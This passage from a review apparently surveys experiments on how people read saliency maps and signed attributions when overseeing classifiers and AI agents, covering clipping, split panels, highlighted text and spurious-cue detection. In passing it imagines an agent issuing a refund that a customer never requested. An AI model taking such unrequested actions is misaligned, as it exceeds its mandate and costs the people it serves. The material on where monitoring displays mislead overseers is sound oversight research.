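Without clipping, a map can leave much of the attribution invisible, as their own images show. In one example, they explained why an image classifier had labeled a photograph "fireboat". A map of the positive attributions lit up some water jets on the left but missed others on the right and the structure of the boat. It looked much like a map of only the 500 strongest pixels, which held just 7.7% of the total attribution. Over 63 images, viewers would have needed to see about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels to cover 80% of the attribution, so the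 dark parts of an unclipped map may together hold most of the influence.

In one study, however, five eye doctors preferred unclipped maps to clipped ones by about two to one across 87 retinal photographs. Both maps showed the same attributions for a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The unclipped maps missed important features more often but highlighted irrelevant ones less often. In a second comparison, using 51 photographs, the doctors preferred simple outlines around the important regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one. The study didn't measure whether the clipped or unclipped maps improved diagnosis, and it didn't test separate panels for positive and negative attributions.

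The same problem occurs over time. If the software rescales every frame of a game to its own maximum, a frame whose largest attribution is 0.01 looks as intense as one whose largest is 0.90. An overseer watching a video would then see what look like constant strong reactions from an agent whose estimate was barely changing. Using a fixed scale for the whole recording avoids this, but leaves frames with small attributions almost blank.

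### Comparing one panel with another

Even when the panels of a split view share a scale, people must compare things that are some distance apart. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version of this task by showing people two parallel lines, each with a marked point, and asking how far apart the points were as a percentage of the line's length. People did this less accurately than they located a point on a single line, and their accuracy fell further when the lines were shifted so that they no longer started level with each other. Cleveland and McGill also found that the distance between two objects affects how accurately people compare them.

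Both findings suggest that people will make errors when they compare a patch in the "good news" panel with one in the "bad news" panel. They don't show how large those errors would be, because the participants compared marks on lines and graphs. Comparing two colors across panels could be harder, because color is harder to judge. It could also be easier in one respect, because an overseer often needs to know only which effect was larger.

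The alternative is to put everything on one picture, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that attributions drawn over an image hide parts of it, and that when they appear separately, the viewer loses track of which part of the image each one belongs to. Possible compromises include outlines and a button that switches the attributions on and off. The CoinRun interface kept an unaltered frame beside its two panels, which addressed both problems but made viewers look back and forth among three pictures.

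Saliency maps drawn on the same picture can also obscure each other. Greydanus and colleagues drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's map in red on the same Atari frames. In one Space Invaders scene, the actor's map highlighted the alien that the agent was about to shoot. The researchers concede that the blue was hard to see because the critic's map highlighted a nearby alien that had just been destroyed.

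Positive and negative patches are often very close together. Sundararajan and colleagues found that negative pixels in the fireboat image always appeared next to positive ones. They attribute this to the network's edge detection, with one sign on each side of an edge. They advise showing experts both signs at first, then hiding the negative pixels if they are mostly redundant.

That is reasonable for labeling a boat but riskier for an agent, because an overseer who stops seeing negative attributions in ordinary frames won't see them in the unusual frame where they matter. The CoinRun developers had a similar case, in which the attributions for a single buzzsaw feature were positive at one position and negative at the next. A viewer would easily see that the two patches were neighbors on a combined map, but would have to compare their positions across panels in a split view.

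A third design draws only the net effect, so the viewer doesn't have to subtract, but this hides cases where the two opposing effects nearly cancel out. A designer could avoid this problem by showing the net effect and its two parts when the viewer points at an object.

### How people read highlighted words

Experiments on text have tested saliency displays directly, but only unsigned ones. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with every word on a red background of varying intensity. Participants believed the colors came from a model judging whether the review was favorable, but the colors were random so that the researchers could separate the effect of a color from the effect of the word under it. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the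 model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Color intensity had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so the basic message got through. But words with the same color did not always get the same rating:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have larger colored boxes, which may explain the rise.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and so did words that ranked low in color intensity within their sentence.
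- Words with a strong emotional charge got higher ratings. The researchers suspect that people mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them.
- Ratings drifted upward as the session went on.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people who saw attributions computed by integrated gradients. The word-length effect appeared in every study. The other effects were less consistent; the rank effect, for example, appeared in both English studies but not in the German one.

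The third effect may be the most worrying for oversight. A saliency map is most useful when it shows that an agent relies on something a person wouldn't. One participant couldn't see why a period highlighted in red would matter and rated it 3 out of 7. An overseer could discount a bright patch on background scenery for the same reason.

The comments also bear on how people locate zero. Some participants treated a very light color as different in kind from no color, although the two stood for almost the same number. On a two-color map, where the colors fade toward zero from both sides, a viewer who does this could read an attribution of −0.01 as a definite negative influence and one of 0 as no influence. Others wrote that they had ranked the shades within a sentence, and one explained a rating of 3 by calling a word the "third darkest". People who judge colors relative to each other have no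 fixed zero point. None of these participants saw a two-color map, so it is still unknown how often viewers would misplace its zero.

Darkness can also mislead because its meaning differs between displays. Mapmakers commonly use darker shades for larger amounts, and the highlighted words follow the same rule. In the green and red maps that Sundararajan and colleagues used, the strongest attributions are the brightest and the weakest fade to black, so someone who expected darker to mean more would read the strengths backwards.

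Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the study with 60 people. First, they predicted how people would misjudge each word and adjusted its color to compensate. This removed the drift over the session but produced a different word-length distortion. Second, they replaced the colors with a row of bars, one per word, in a separate strip with a fixed top and bottom. The bars eliminated the word-length effect, because every word got the same amount of drawing space, but the effect of rank remained.

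Bars could suit signed attributions well because people judge length better than color, and bars that rise or fall from a line at zero would give viewers a fixed reference point. In a game, a short list beside the frame could show a bar for each object, such as +0.12 for the coin and −0.07 for the saw. However, the bars in the experiment were unsigned, and such a list works only if the software can divide the frame into objects.

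The colors of neighboring words also affect how people rate a word. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colors were random (64 people), the rating of a moderately colored word moved toward the color of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and away from the color of an unrelated neighbor. When the colors came from SHAP values (36 people), the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead and went in both directions.

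The pattern is too unstable to correct for. Jacovi and colleagues describe their result as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. If something similar happens in pictures, a strong patch on a coin could change how people read a weak patch on the saw beside it, but these experiments can't show whether it does. They apply more directly to language-model agents, whose inputs are mostly text.

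### Graded color compared with boxes

Designers can box the important parts of an image instead of relying on people to read shades of color. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared the two approaches by having participants search gray satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant. A neural network estimated how likely each spot was to contain one. "Soft" highlighting tinted the photograph red, more strongly where the network was more confident. "Hard" highlighting drew a red box wherever the network's confidence exceeded a threshold.

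In one experiment, 90 people each searched 36 photographs for restaurants, and a third of the photographs contained none. A buzzer sounded after every wrong click. People found 70.7% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% with no help. On photographs without a restaurant, they took longer to give up with soft highlighting (11.3 seconds) than with boxes (9.6 seconds) or no help (9.4 seconds).

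Another 90 people did the task without the buzzer, so they didn't learn about a mistake until they had submitted an answer. They found far fewer restaurants: 34% with soft highlighting, 29% with boxes and 18% with no help. Both kinds of highlighting also made people more likely to report a restaurant where there was none. On a score that combines hits and false alarms, people did clearly better with highlighting than without it, but only marginally better with soft highlighting than with boxes. Overseeing an agent is closer to this second experiment, because overseers get no immediate signal when they misread the agent.

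Poor highlights can be worse than none. In an earlier experiment, 31 people looked for handwritten 2s among other digits, and random highlighting appeared to make them miss more 2s than having none. Kneusel and Mozer also cite a study of mammograms in which highlighting the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as highlighting nothing.

The soft highlights worked even though their format has a known weakness. The network's confidence set the saturation of the red, while the photograph set the lightness. Lee and colleagues found that these two properties interfere, with the typical error in judging saturation rising from 15% to 22% of the range when lightness varied. Saliency colors laid over a game frame have the same problem, since equally strong patches over a bright sky and a dark cave may look different in strength.

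Still, the satellite study shows that people can use graded color to decide where to look. It doesn't show that they can use it to draw correct conclusions about a model, because the highlights marked where the target probably was, not what had influenced an output.

### What red means

Hue is poorly suited to showing amounts, as *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* notes, so designers tend to use it for categories. They don't agree on which categories. An overseer who uses several tools could meet all of these:

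| Display | What a red patch marks |
|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues, Atari games | Whatever influences the critic, in either direction (blue is for the actor) |
| CoinRun panels | A type of object, for example buzzsaws |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, photographs | What lowered the output (green is for what raised it) |
| Zennit's default | What raised the output |
| Schuff and colleagues, text | Importance, with no sign |
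| Kneusel and Mozer, satellite images | A likely location of the target |

Some displays for text classifiers give red and green another meaning. They show words that favor one class in red and words that favor the other in green, so neither color indicates something bad.

The CoinRun panels are the easiest to misread in this way, because they have a sign but don't use color to show it. In one published frame, red buzzsaw patches appear in both the "good news" and the "bad news" panels. A viewer who reads red as a warning could mistake the patch in the "good news" panel for a danger, although it marks something that raised the estimated chance of success. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labeling every map with the output it explains and the sign of the attributions it shows. A CoinRun panel would also need a legend for its object colors, and the interface already includes one.

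People with red-green color blindness, the most common kind, may be unable to tell what raised the output from what lowered it on a combined map in red and green. Blue and orange are safer. A split view prevents this error in any colors because each sign has its own panel, but color-blind viewers could still confuse two types of object in the CoinRun panels. Kneusel and Mozer admitted only people with normal color vision to their first two experiments, which used shades of gray. The studies of red text highlights did not analyze color vision as a factor, so they don't show how much accuracy a color-blind overseer would lose.

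## Experiments comparing signed and unsigned highlights

People who read every color correctly may still not make better decisions. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this by having people spot fake hotel reviews with the help of highlighted words. Signed highlights raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while unsigned ones made no detectable difference. This is weaker support for showing the sign than it appears, because the colors in this task nearly reveal the model's answer, and people may have gained by following the model rather than by understanding it.

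### The hotel-review experiments

The 1,600 reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers wrote the other half by imagining a stay. A linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, classified 86.3% of new reviews correctly. It associated the word "Chicago" with fakes, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

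In the main experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews. All of them first studied written guidelines and ten example reviews with signed highlights. Lai and colleagues then gave each of six groups (80 people per group) a different kind of help:

- no help
- unsigned highlights, with the ten most heavily weighted words in shades of blue
- signed highlights, with the same ten words in green (genuine) or red (fake), darker for larger weights
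- signed highlights and the model's prediction
- signed highlights, the prediction and the guidelines
- all of these and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate

People without help were correct about 60% of the time. Their accuracy was not detectably different with unsigned highlights (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly higher than with unsigned highlights (p < 0.001). The prediction, the guidelines and the accuracy statement did not significantly improve accuracy further.

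Both kinds of highlights marked the same words, so the comparison isolates the effect of the sign. However, the result applies to viewers who have just been taught what the colors mean. The unsigned group had the same lesson and may have remembered that "Chicago" was red, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Another experiment, with 480 new participants, is harder to interpret. It compared three ways of choosing and coloring the words, each with and without a tutorial. One used the linear classifier's weights again. The other two explained BERT, a neural language model that classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. One of these used LIME, which produces signed weights because it fits a linear model around a single input. The other used BERT's attention values, which run from 0 to 1 and have no sign. Participants did best with the linear classifier's words, second best with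 LIME and worst with attention.

Lai and colleagues take the poor result for attention as further evidence that the sign matters, but only the main experiment isolates the effect of the sign. LIME and attention also pick out different words, and the people who had a tutorial studied different examples. Accuracy differed significantly between the linear classifier and LIME even though both gave signed highlights, so the attribution method matters too.

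### Reading the answer off the colors

In one tutorial example, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green words were "on", "that" and "very". The model predicted that the review was fake. A reader could infer this by counting seven red words and three green ones, without knowing why "back" would suggest that a review is fake.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, measured how well signed highlights reveal a classifier's prediction. They used the same collection of reviews and a similar linear classifier, and added up the LIME weights of the 15 most important words in each of 320 reviews. The total failed to match the classifier's prediction in only 3% of cases. A person counting colors would do less well, because the researchers had exact weights and chose the best cutoff, but the colors still reveal most of the answer.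 Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had left the sign out of an earlier experiment because it reveals the prediction.

It would take surprisingly little copying to produce the whole gain. Suppose the colors always reveal the prediction, and a person copies it on a share $f$ of the reviews and is right 60% of the time on the rest. Then

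$$0.60(1-f) + 0.86f = 0.70,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.38$. Copying the model on fewer than four reviews in ten would be enough, with no understanding at all.

The 2020 experiment had no group that saw unsigned highlights together with the model's prediction. If such a group had done as well as the signed group, the signs would have helped no more than stating the prediction. Lai and Tan included this group in their earlier experiment, which used the same reviews and a linear classifier with 87% accuracy. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time. The prediction alone raised this to 61.9%, and the prediction with unsigned blue highlights raised it to 72.5%, about as high as signed highlights alone in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two experiments trained people differently, but it fits with the finding that the prediction added nothing significant once people had the red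 and green words.

An overseer is most needed when the model is wrong, and the earlier experiment contains enough information to work out how people did on those reviews. Lai and Tan's measure of "trust" is the share of reviews on which a person's answer matched the model's prediction. With the prediction and blue highlights, it was 78.7%. (Highlighting random words also raised trust above the level for the prediction alone, to 73.4%.) Let $b$ be the rate at which people agreed with wrong predictions. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who agrees with a wrong prediction is wrong and anyone who disagrees is right. Trust and accuracy therefore differ only on the 13% of reviews that the model got wrong:

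$$0.787 - 0.725 = 0.13\,\big(b - (1-b)\big).$$

This gives $b \approx 0.74$. People were right about only 26% of the reviews that the model got wrong, compared with 79% of those it got right. The display raised their average accuracy by leading them to follow the model, so they also shared most of its mistakes. They saw a written prediction instead of signed colors, so this figure suggests that signed highlights may carry the same risk but doesn't measure it.

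The supplement to the 2020 paper reports that people agreed significantly more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones. But this would happen even if the highlights didn't help them spot errors. For example, someone who copies the model on 40% of reviews and judges the rest correctly 60% of the time agrees with 76% of correct predictions and 64% of wrong ones.

Reingold and colleagues selected 20 reviews, 8 of which the model got wrong, so always copying the model would give only 12 correct answers. All 178 participants saw the model's predictions. One group saw no highlights, another saw only the words that supported the prediction, and a third saw the words for and against it, in orange and blue. The fourth group saw the supporting words, plus the prediction and highlights of a second model that disagreed with the first.

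Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, or between any of them and 45 people who had no help and were right 61% of the time. This would be expected if people mostly follow the display, because following a model helps when it is right 86% of the time but not when it is right 60% of the time. If the two colors had taught people to recognize fakes or to know which predictions to doubt, accuracy could have risen here too, although an experiment with about 45 people per group might not detect a small improvement.

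People who saw both signs also agreed with wrong predictions more often than people who saw the second model disagree (p = 0.009). Words that count against a prediction seem to be a weaker warning than another model's opposite conclusion. One participant who saw both signs wrote that the display made it easy to see how many key words there were of each type, which suggests that this person was counting colors.

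### What people remember when the colors are gone

Letting people study the highlights and then removing them can separate understanding from copying. Lai and colleagues did this with another 480 people, most of whom had a tutorial and then judged reviews without help. Accuracy after a tutorial was around 60%. It was higher with each of the five tutorials than with no tutorial, but the difference was significant for only two.

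Interviews suggest why the gain was small. All 12 people who studied highlighted examples in person were confused about why particular words counted, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 relied on memorizing words or matching patterns. One recited that "I" and "Chicago" meant a fake review, but couldn't find "rhyme or reason" in the words.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same reviews in a harder test. Its 173 participants guessed the model's prediction for a review, then edited the text to make the model less confident without changing the experience the review described. They practiced on two reviews with highlights before each test review, which had none because highlights might reveal the prediction.

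No kind of explanation made people significantly better at guessing BERT's prediction. All groups were right between 53% and 61% of the time. Integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun panels, did help people edit reviews to reverse the prediction during practice (23.6% of reviews, against 15.0% for people without highlights). On the test reviews, this advantage almost disappeared (13.6% against 12.4%).

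Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, used its weights for the highlights, and gave people a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer. These people reversed the prediction on 31.6% of the test reviews, the best result. The list is signed, but it summarizes the whole model instead of explaining one input. People apparently found it easier to remember a few general associations than to work them out from individual highlights.

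### When the sign looks wrong

A highlight's sign is most informative when it contradicts what the viewer expects. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied such cases in Amazon product reviews. Their classifiers had learned that "problems" predicts a positive review and that "fit" predicts a negative one. Both associations are sound, since satisfied customers write "without any problems" and people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit.

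The researchers showed each of 300 people four words like these and asked whether each word was a sign of a positive or a negative review. They also asked for situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50 had no tools. The others had 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, common phrases containing it (such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes"), a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and negative, or the chart combined with either of the other two. Compared with having no tools, the significant improvements were as follows:

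| Tools | Better at judging the sign | Better at giving valid situations |
|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes |
| Common phrases | Yes | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | No |
| Example reviews and pie chart | Yes | No |
| Common phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes |

People without tools got the sign right half the time, the same as guessing. This supports signed displays more strongly than the hotel-review result does. An unsigned highlight would show a viewer that "problems" mattered but not in which direction, and viewers can't intuit the direction for words like this one. The researchers chose the words to be confusing, so people would presumably do better on ordinary ones.

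The pie chart has the same weakness as the red and green words, because it contains the answer. People who saw only the chart judged the sign correctly more often but were no better at explaining it, and they didn't find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that such evidence can lead people to accept that a model is right without understanding why. They recommend combining the chart with phrases or examples, which gave the best results across all their measures.

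None of the tools changed people's confidence, which stayed near the middle of a five-point scale in every group even as the share of correct answers rose. Comparing users' confidence would therefore have given no reason to prefer any of the tools to having none.

### Evidence for and against each answer

The hotel-review highlights show evidence about one prediction. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) proposes that a system should instead let people choose a hypothesis and show them the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending an answer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents such a tool for skin-cancer images that shows positive and negative evidence for each possible diagnosis.

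To decide what counts as evidence for or against, the tool uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, define it for a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$ as

$$\text{woe}(h:e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

If a fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, a fever has a weight of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in favor of flu. If it were half as common, the weight would be −0.69. A negative weight means that the evidence is less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Because the comparison is with the competing hypothesis, it doesn't need a baseline such as a black image or a row of zeros. The weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added, provided that each calculation takes the earlier pieces into account.

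Alvarez-Melis and colleagues drew signed weights as blue and red bars on either side of zero and gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes. Some still confused negative evidence with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. In a game, the same mistake would be to read a negative weight on the agent's speed as meaning that the agent is moving backward.

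In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on 302 people, who estimated whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. By design, the model was wrong about six of the houses. All participants saw positive and negative evidence, such as the house's age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. The second saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price range the signs referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three ranges, also without a prediction.

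| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence about an unnamed range | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three ranges | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score penalizes people for being confident and wrong, or right but unsure. The third group scored significantly better than the other two and took no longer. The second group's result shows that a signed display is less useful when viewers don't know which output it explains. In a follow-up with 95 people who described their reasoning, those with evidence about an unnamed range often ignored it and relied on the features of the house.

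The evidence could still reveal the model's hidden prediction. The model had learned from equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses, so the range with the highest total evidence was also the one it predicted. For one house in the follow-up, all the evidence about "medium" was positive and the evidence about "high" was strongly negative. Everyone who saw all three ranges chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". The approach helped more when the evidence for two ranges was close. People then noticed that both were plausible and used what they knew about houses.

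Le and colleagues varied whether people could compare the evidence for one answer with that for the others. For an agent's next action, the equivalent would be to show the evidence for "left" and "right" together. Every group saw both signs, so the experiment did not test whether showing the sign helps.

### From reviews to agents

In the hotel-review and house-price experiments, people judged the same thing the model predicted, so the colors could reveal the answer. An overseer usually needs to judge something other than what the network estimates. In CoinRun, a frame with more "good news" than "bad news" shows at most that the critic's estimate is above its baseline. Counting colored patches can't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or merely tends to run to the right, or whether it has a fault. The ten-point gain from signed highlights therefore can't be expected to carry over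 to these judgments.

Predicting the agent's next move is an exception. If a display shows a signed map for every available action, a viewer can often predict correctly by picking the action with the highest total, without understanding the agent. A good score on that task would be as ambiguous as the hotel-review result.

The overseer of a language-model agent often already knows what the agent did and wants to know whether it was justified. The agent that issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about a late delivery must have had something in its history that made the refund likely. A signed map of that history would therefore probably show more text that raised the refund's probability than text that lowered it. An overseer who had learned to count colors might take this as a reason to approve the refund, but it only shows that the agent chose it.

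The experiments also used linear classifiers and BERT, which are much simpler than current agents, and most of the participants were crowd workers with no experience of oversight. But Arora and colleagues' method would work for agents. Experimenters could let people study signed displays of a game agent, remove the displays so that people couldn't copy answers from the colors, and then ask them to rearrange a level so that the agent behaves differently. Running the agent on the new level would show whether they had succeeded.

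## Experiments on catching classifier errors with saliency maps

An overseer who copies a model's answers also copies its mistakes, so a display is most useful if it helps people notice when the model is wrong. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tested whether saliency maps do this, mostly with image classifiers. The maps sometimes helped, mainly when viewers already had a good idea of what the right feature was, but they rarely led people to reject a model that gave correct answers for a bad reason. Only one of the main experiments clearly used signed maps, and none compared signed with unsigned maps.

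### Predicting when a classifier will fail

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a photograph. Each person answered 14 questions, and for each one saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, including correct detections, misses and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw signed maps of these examples, with evidence for the label in red and against it in blue. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about, so the colors couldn't reveal the answer.

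People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without (p = 0.045). The published percentages contain enough information to work out where the gain came from:

| What the network did | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| Missed the animal | 29.7% | 43.8% |

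Almost all of the gain came from photographs that the network got wrong, which is where an overseer needs help. People who saw the maps still predicted fewer than half of the errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate types of result, so this pattern needs its own test.

Both groups overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. Someone who always predicted that the network would report the animal would have scored 71.4%, because the set included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

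The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people with maps mostly named features a map can highlight, such as legs or a saddle (83.9% of the features they mentioned, against 54.6% without maps). They said less about general properties such as lighting and contrast, which can also cause errors but which a map can't highlight. The maps were also nearly blank when the network missed an animal, because a map shows the evidence the network used and can't show a feature it failed to detect.

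### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people in each. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map, which shows only positive evidence, and judged whether the network had identified the species correctly. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed to people accepting wrong predictions.

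In another study, people saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and picked the species they thought was correct. The researchers left out the species' names so that people had to use the maps. People chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they could identify the species the network had chosen in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. The maps gave people some idea of the network's answer but did not detectably help them judge whether it was correct.

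The same paper tested BagNet, a network that adds up the evidence for each species across small regions of the picture and chooses the species with the highest total. Its maps run from blue to red, so people only had to find the reddest of the four maps to know the network's answer. They found it for 50.4% of the network's correct predictions and 30.0% of its wrong ones. If an agent's display had a map for every action, viewers might therefore often fail to identify the action with the highest total, at least when several maps look alike.

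*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to grade vague qualities on fine scales, which produces unreliable answers. This objection applies less to the choice among four species, because people only had to pick one.

Maps also need to be better than simpler kinds of help. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public, who judged whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. About half of them judged ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most people saw one further aid:

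| Further aid | Correct judgments, ImageNet | Correct judgments, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of the picture that best preserves the classifier's confidence in its label. The map of the most noticeable object came from software that had no access to the classifier, so it contained no information about why the classifier chose its label. On ImageNet, the attribution maps were not significantly better than this map.

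These averages come from a set in which about two thirds of the labels were wrong, including some for photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier. The maps appeared more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, software that accepted any label above a confidence threshold was right about 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and the classifier's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a map were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the map made without the classifier gave a similar improvement, so the maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object rather than by showing how the classifier worked.

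With dog breeds, people who used the maps did worse than the software alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most people can recognize a cooking pot without help but can't tell similar breeds apart. A map that highlights a dog's body doesn't teach people how to distinguish its breed from similar ones.

The researchers had also planned to test integrated gradients but dropped it after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The CoinRun panels might have done better, because their developers smoothed the attributions.

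### Known and unknown faults

A classifier can also give the correct label for the wrong reason. If every beagle in the training photographs stands in a canyon, a network can learn to recognize canyons and still label every beagle in similar photographs correctly. The canyon is a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately built dog-breed classifiers with this and other faults. They asked 54 people, most with machine learning experience, to act as quality testers and rate whether each classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The testers saw photographs, the predicted breeds and strength-only maps.

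They firmly rejected a classifier trained on scrambled labels and one whose last layer the researchers had reset. But they did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and hardly used the maps. The classifier that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs. Its average ratings depended on the type of map:

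| Type of map | Sound classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of a picture. With SmoothGrad or plain gradients, people became much more doubtful of the faulty classifier, one of the better results for saliency maps. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one. The study had no group without maps, so some of the doubt could have come from the odd backgrounds in the photographs, but the backgrounds would not explain why integrated gradients did so much worse than the other two methods.

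The 2020 experiment didn't vary what people knew beforehand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did so with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings on the same scale, where a useful explanation should lower the rating of a faulty classifier:

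| Help | Not told, sound | Not told, faulty | Told, sound | Told, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty classifier 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not they knew about the cues. People without explanations rated it higher. The only people who rejected it were those who knew about the cues and had a concept test, which measures how strongly a feature chosen in advance affects one of the classifier's outputs.

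Their difficulty wasn't simply that the maps left out the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked nothing except the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are their scores for integrated gradients:

| Pictures | Visible tag, classifier relies on it | Visible tag, classifier ignores it | Blurred background, classifier relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of hands | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
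| X-rays of knees | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

A viewer who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can find the tag on the map. But in the dog photographs, the map highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it, so the viewer could easily wrongly conclude that a sound classifier relied on it. The blurred background was hard to find in every case, even for someone who knew about it.

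The researchers distinguished faulty classifiers from sound ones more directly, by adding the cue to pictures that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a classifier faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can run the same test without a map.

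Someone who doesn't suspect a cue must first come across a picture that contains it and then make a saliency map for the right output. If a hospital tag makes a classifier predict "child", a map of a picture without the tag can't highlight it, and a positive-only map for "adult" may leave the tag blank even when it is in the picture. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) makes the related point that finding a fault depends heavily on which cases people examine.

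The maps may still contain subtler clues, since integrated-gradients maps from faulty and sound classifiers had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on pictures without the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) automatically compares explanations from the two kinds of classifier and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown cues. But a viewer with only one classifier can't make this comparison, and an organization that had a classifier it knew to be sound would probably use that one.

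### Clinicians and biased predictions

Professionals might be better at spotting a bad explanation, because they know their subject better than the public knows dog breeds. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

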